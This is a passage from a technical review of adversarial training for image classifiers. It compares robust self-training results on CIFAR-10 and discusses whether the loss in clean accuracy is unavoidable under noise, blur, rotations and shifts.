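| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, plain adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding unlabelled pictures improved both kinds of accuracy. For plain adversarial training, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. But ordinary training also benefits from the extra pictures. Compared with ordinary training on the same pictures, adversarial training lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy without the unlabelled pictures and 4.6 with them, so more than half of the loss remained. With weaker noise, robust self-training was more accurate on clean pictures than ordinary training on the labelled set.

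Later networks used millions of generated pictures in much the same way. The record CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 87.3% for the 2017 network, so much of the early loss was avoidable. It is still unclear whether more data could remove the last few points, partly because faint noise sometimes changes what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues found this for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, which break an assumption that Raghunathan and colleagues rely on.

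### Theory from 2026

Wang and colleagues, who developed Robust Alignment, extend Schmidt and colleagues' task to include unlabelled data. One classifier learns from the labelled examples and labels the rest, and a second classifier averages the newly labelled examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap between the lower bounds for clean and robust error.

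This agrees with the case for robust self-training but does not fully cover the paper's own method. The theorem needs new, independent examples, whereas methods of this type usually use altered copies of the labelled pictures instead, which contain less new information.

Wang and colleagues propose another cause of the accuracy loss. Adversarial training usually requires the same label for every version of a picture, which may make the network ignore real differences. They would prefer the network's internal activations to change in proportion to the picture, so that halving an attack's change to the picture also halves its effect on the activations, as long as the label stays the same. The gains from Robust Alignment are consistent with this idea but too small to show that it explains most of the loss.

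The geometric account of Salvatore and colleagues, in which networks assign far too many images to each class, concerns robustness and does not predict clean accuracy. Their measurements of CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures, do bear on how much data alone can achieve. The images that CLIP matched closely with "a photo of a cat" varied in about 2,650 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of cats. At CLIP's full resolution, the images that matched a caption of random letters varied in about as many dimensions as those that matched a meaningful caption. More data may make it possible for a network to be both accurate and robust, but the network still seems to need training that rewards robustness.

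### Which results apply to blur and other changes

Most of these arguments are compatible. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found could exist whether or not the conflict between accuracy and robustness is permanent. Yang and colleagues could be right that an accurate, robust classifier exists, even if there is too little training data to find it. The disagreement is over whether classifying photographs is similar enough to the task Tsipras and colleagues studied that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

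For changes other than norm-bounded noise, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists as long as no permitted change can turn pictures of two different classes into the same picture. Yang and colleagues' proof works for any measure of distance, but their measurements used only L∞. The mild blur discussed earlier can change a pixel by 1/3. An L∞ limit large enough to cover that blur would require classes to be 2/3 apart, but the closest CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes are only 0.212 apart. L∞ distance therefore can't settle whether blur can make pictures of two classes identical.

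Blur may cause less conflict between robustness and clean accuracy than noise does. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, an attacked example looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose first feature is misleading. A blurred picture of a cat usually still looks like a cat and is visibly blurred, so a classifier could use fine details when a picture is sharp and overall shape when it isn't, without losing clean accuracy. Very strong blur can still cause a conflict because it can make all pictures look alike. Colour shifts can also cause one when colour separates the classes, as with lemons and limes.

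Results for rotations and shifts show that robust training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random combinations of rotations and shifts, with rotations of up to 30 degrees. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy on the worst cases found by a systematic search rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised these to 95.8% and 75.1%. Their theory allows any change that preserves the correct answer, so it covers rotations as well as noise. Schmidt and colleagues limited their bounds to L∞ noise and left other kinds of change to future work.

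Zhang and colleagues, who developed PUAT, attribute the loss from training on newly generated pictures to a mismatch between the distributions of natural pictures and unnatural adversarial ones. The classifier has to compromise between the two. More realistic attacks should therefore reduce accuracy less, which fits the slight gains from training on StyleGAN pictures. But the AC-GAN pictures of Song and colleagues lowered clean accuracy although they were valid digits and faces, so a recognisable picture may not be natural enough to prevent the loss.
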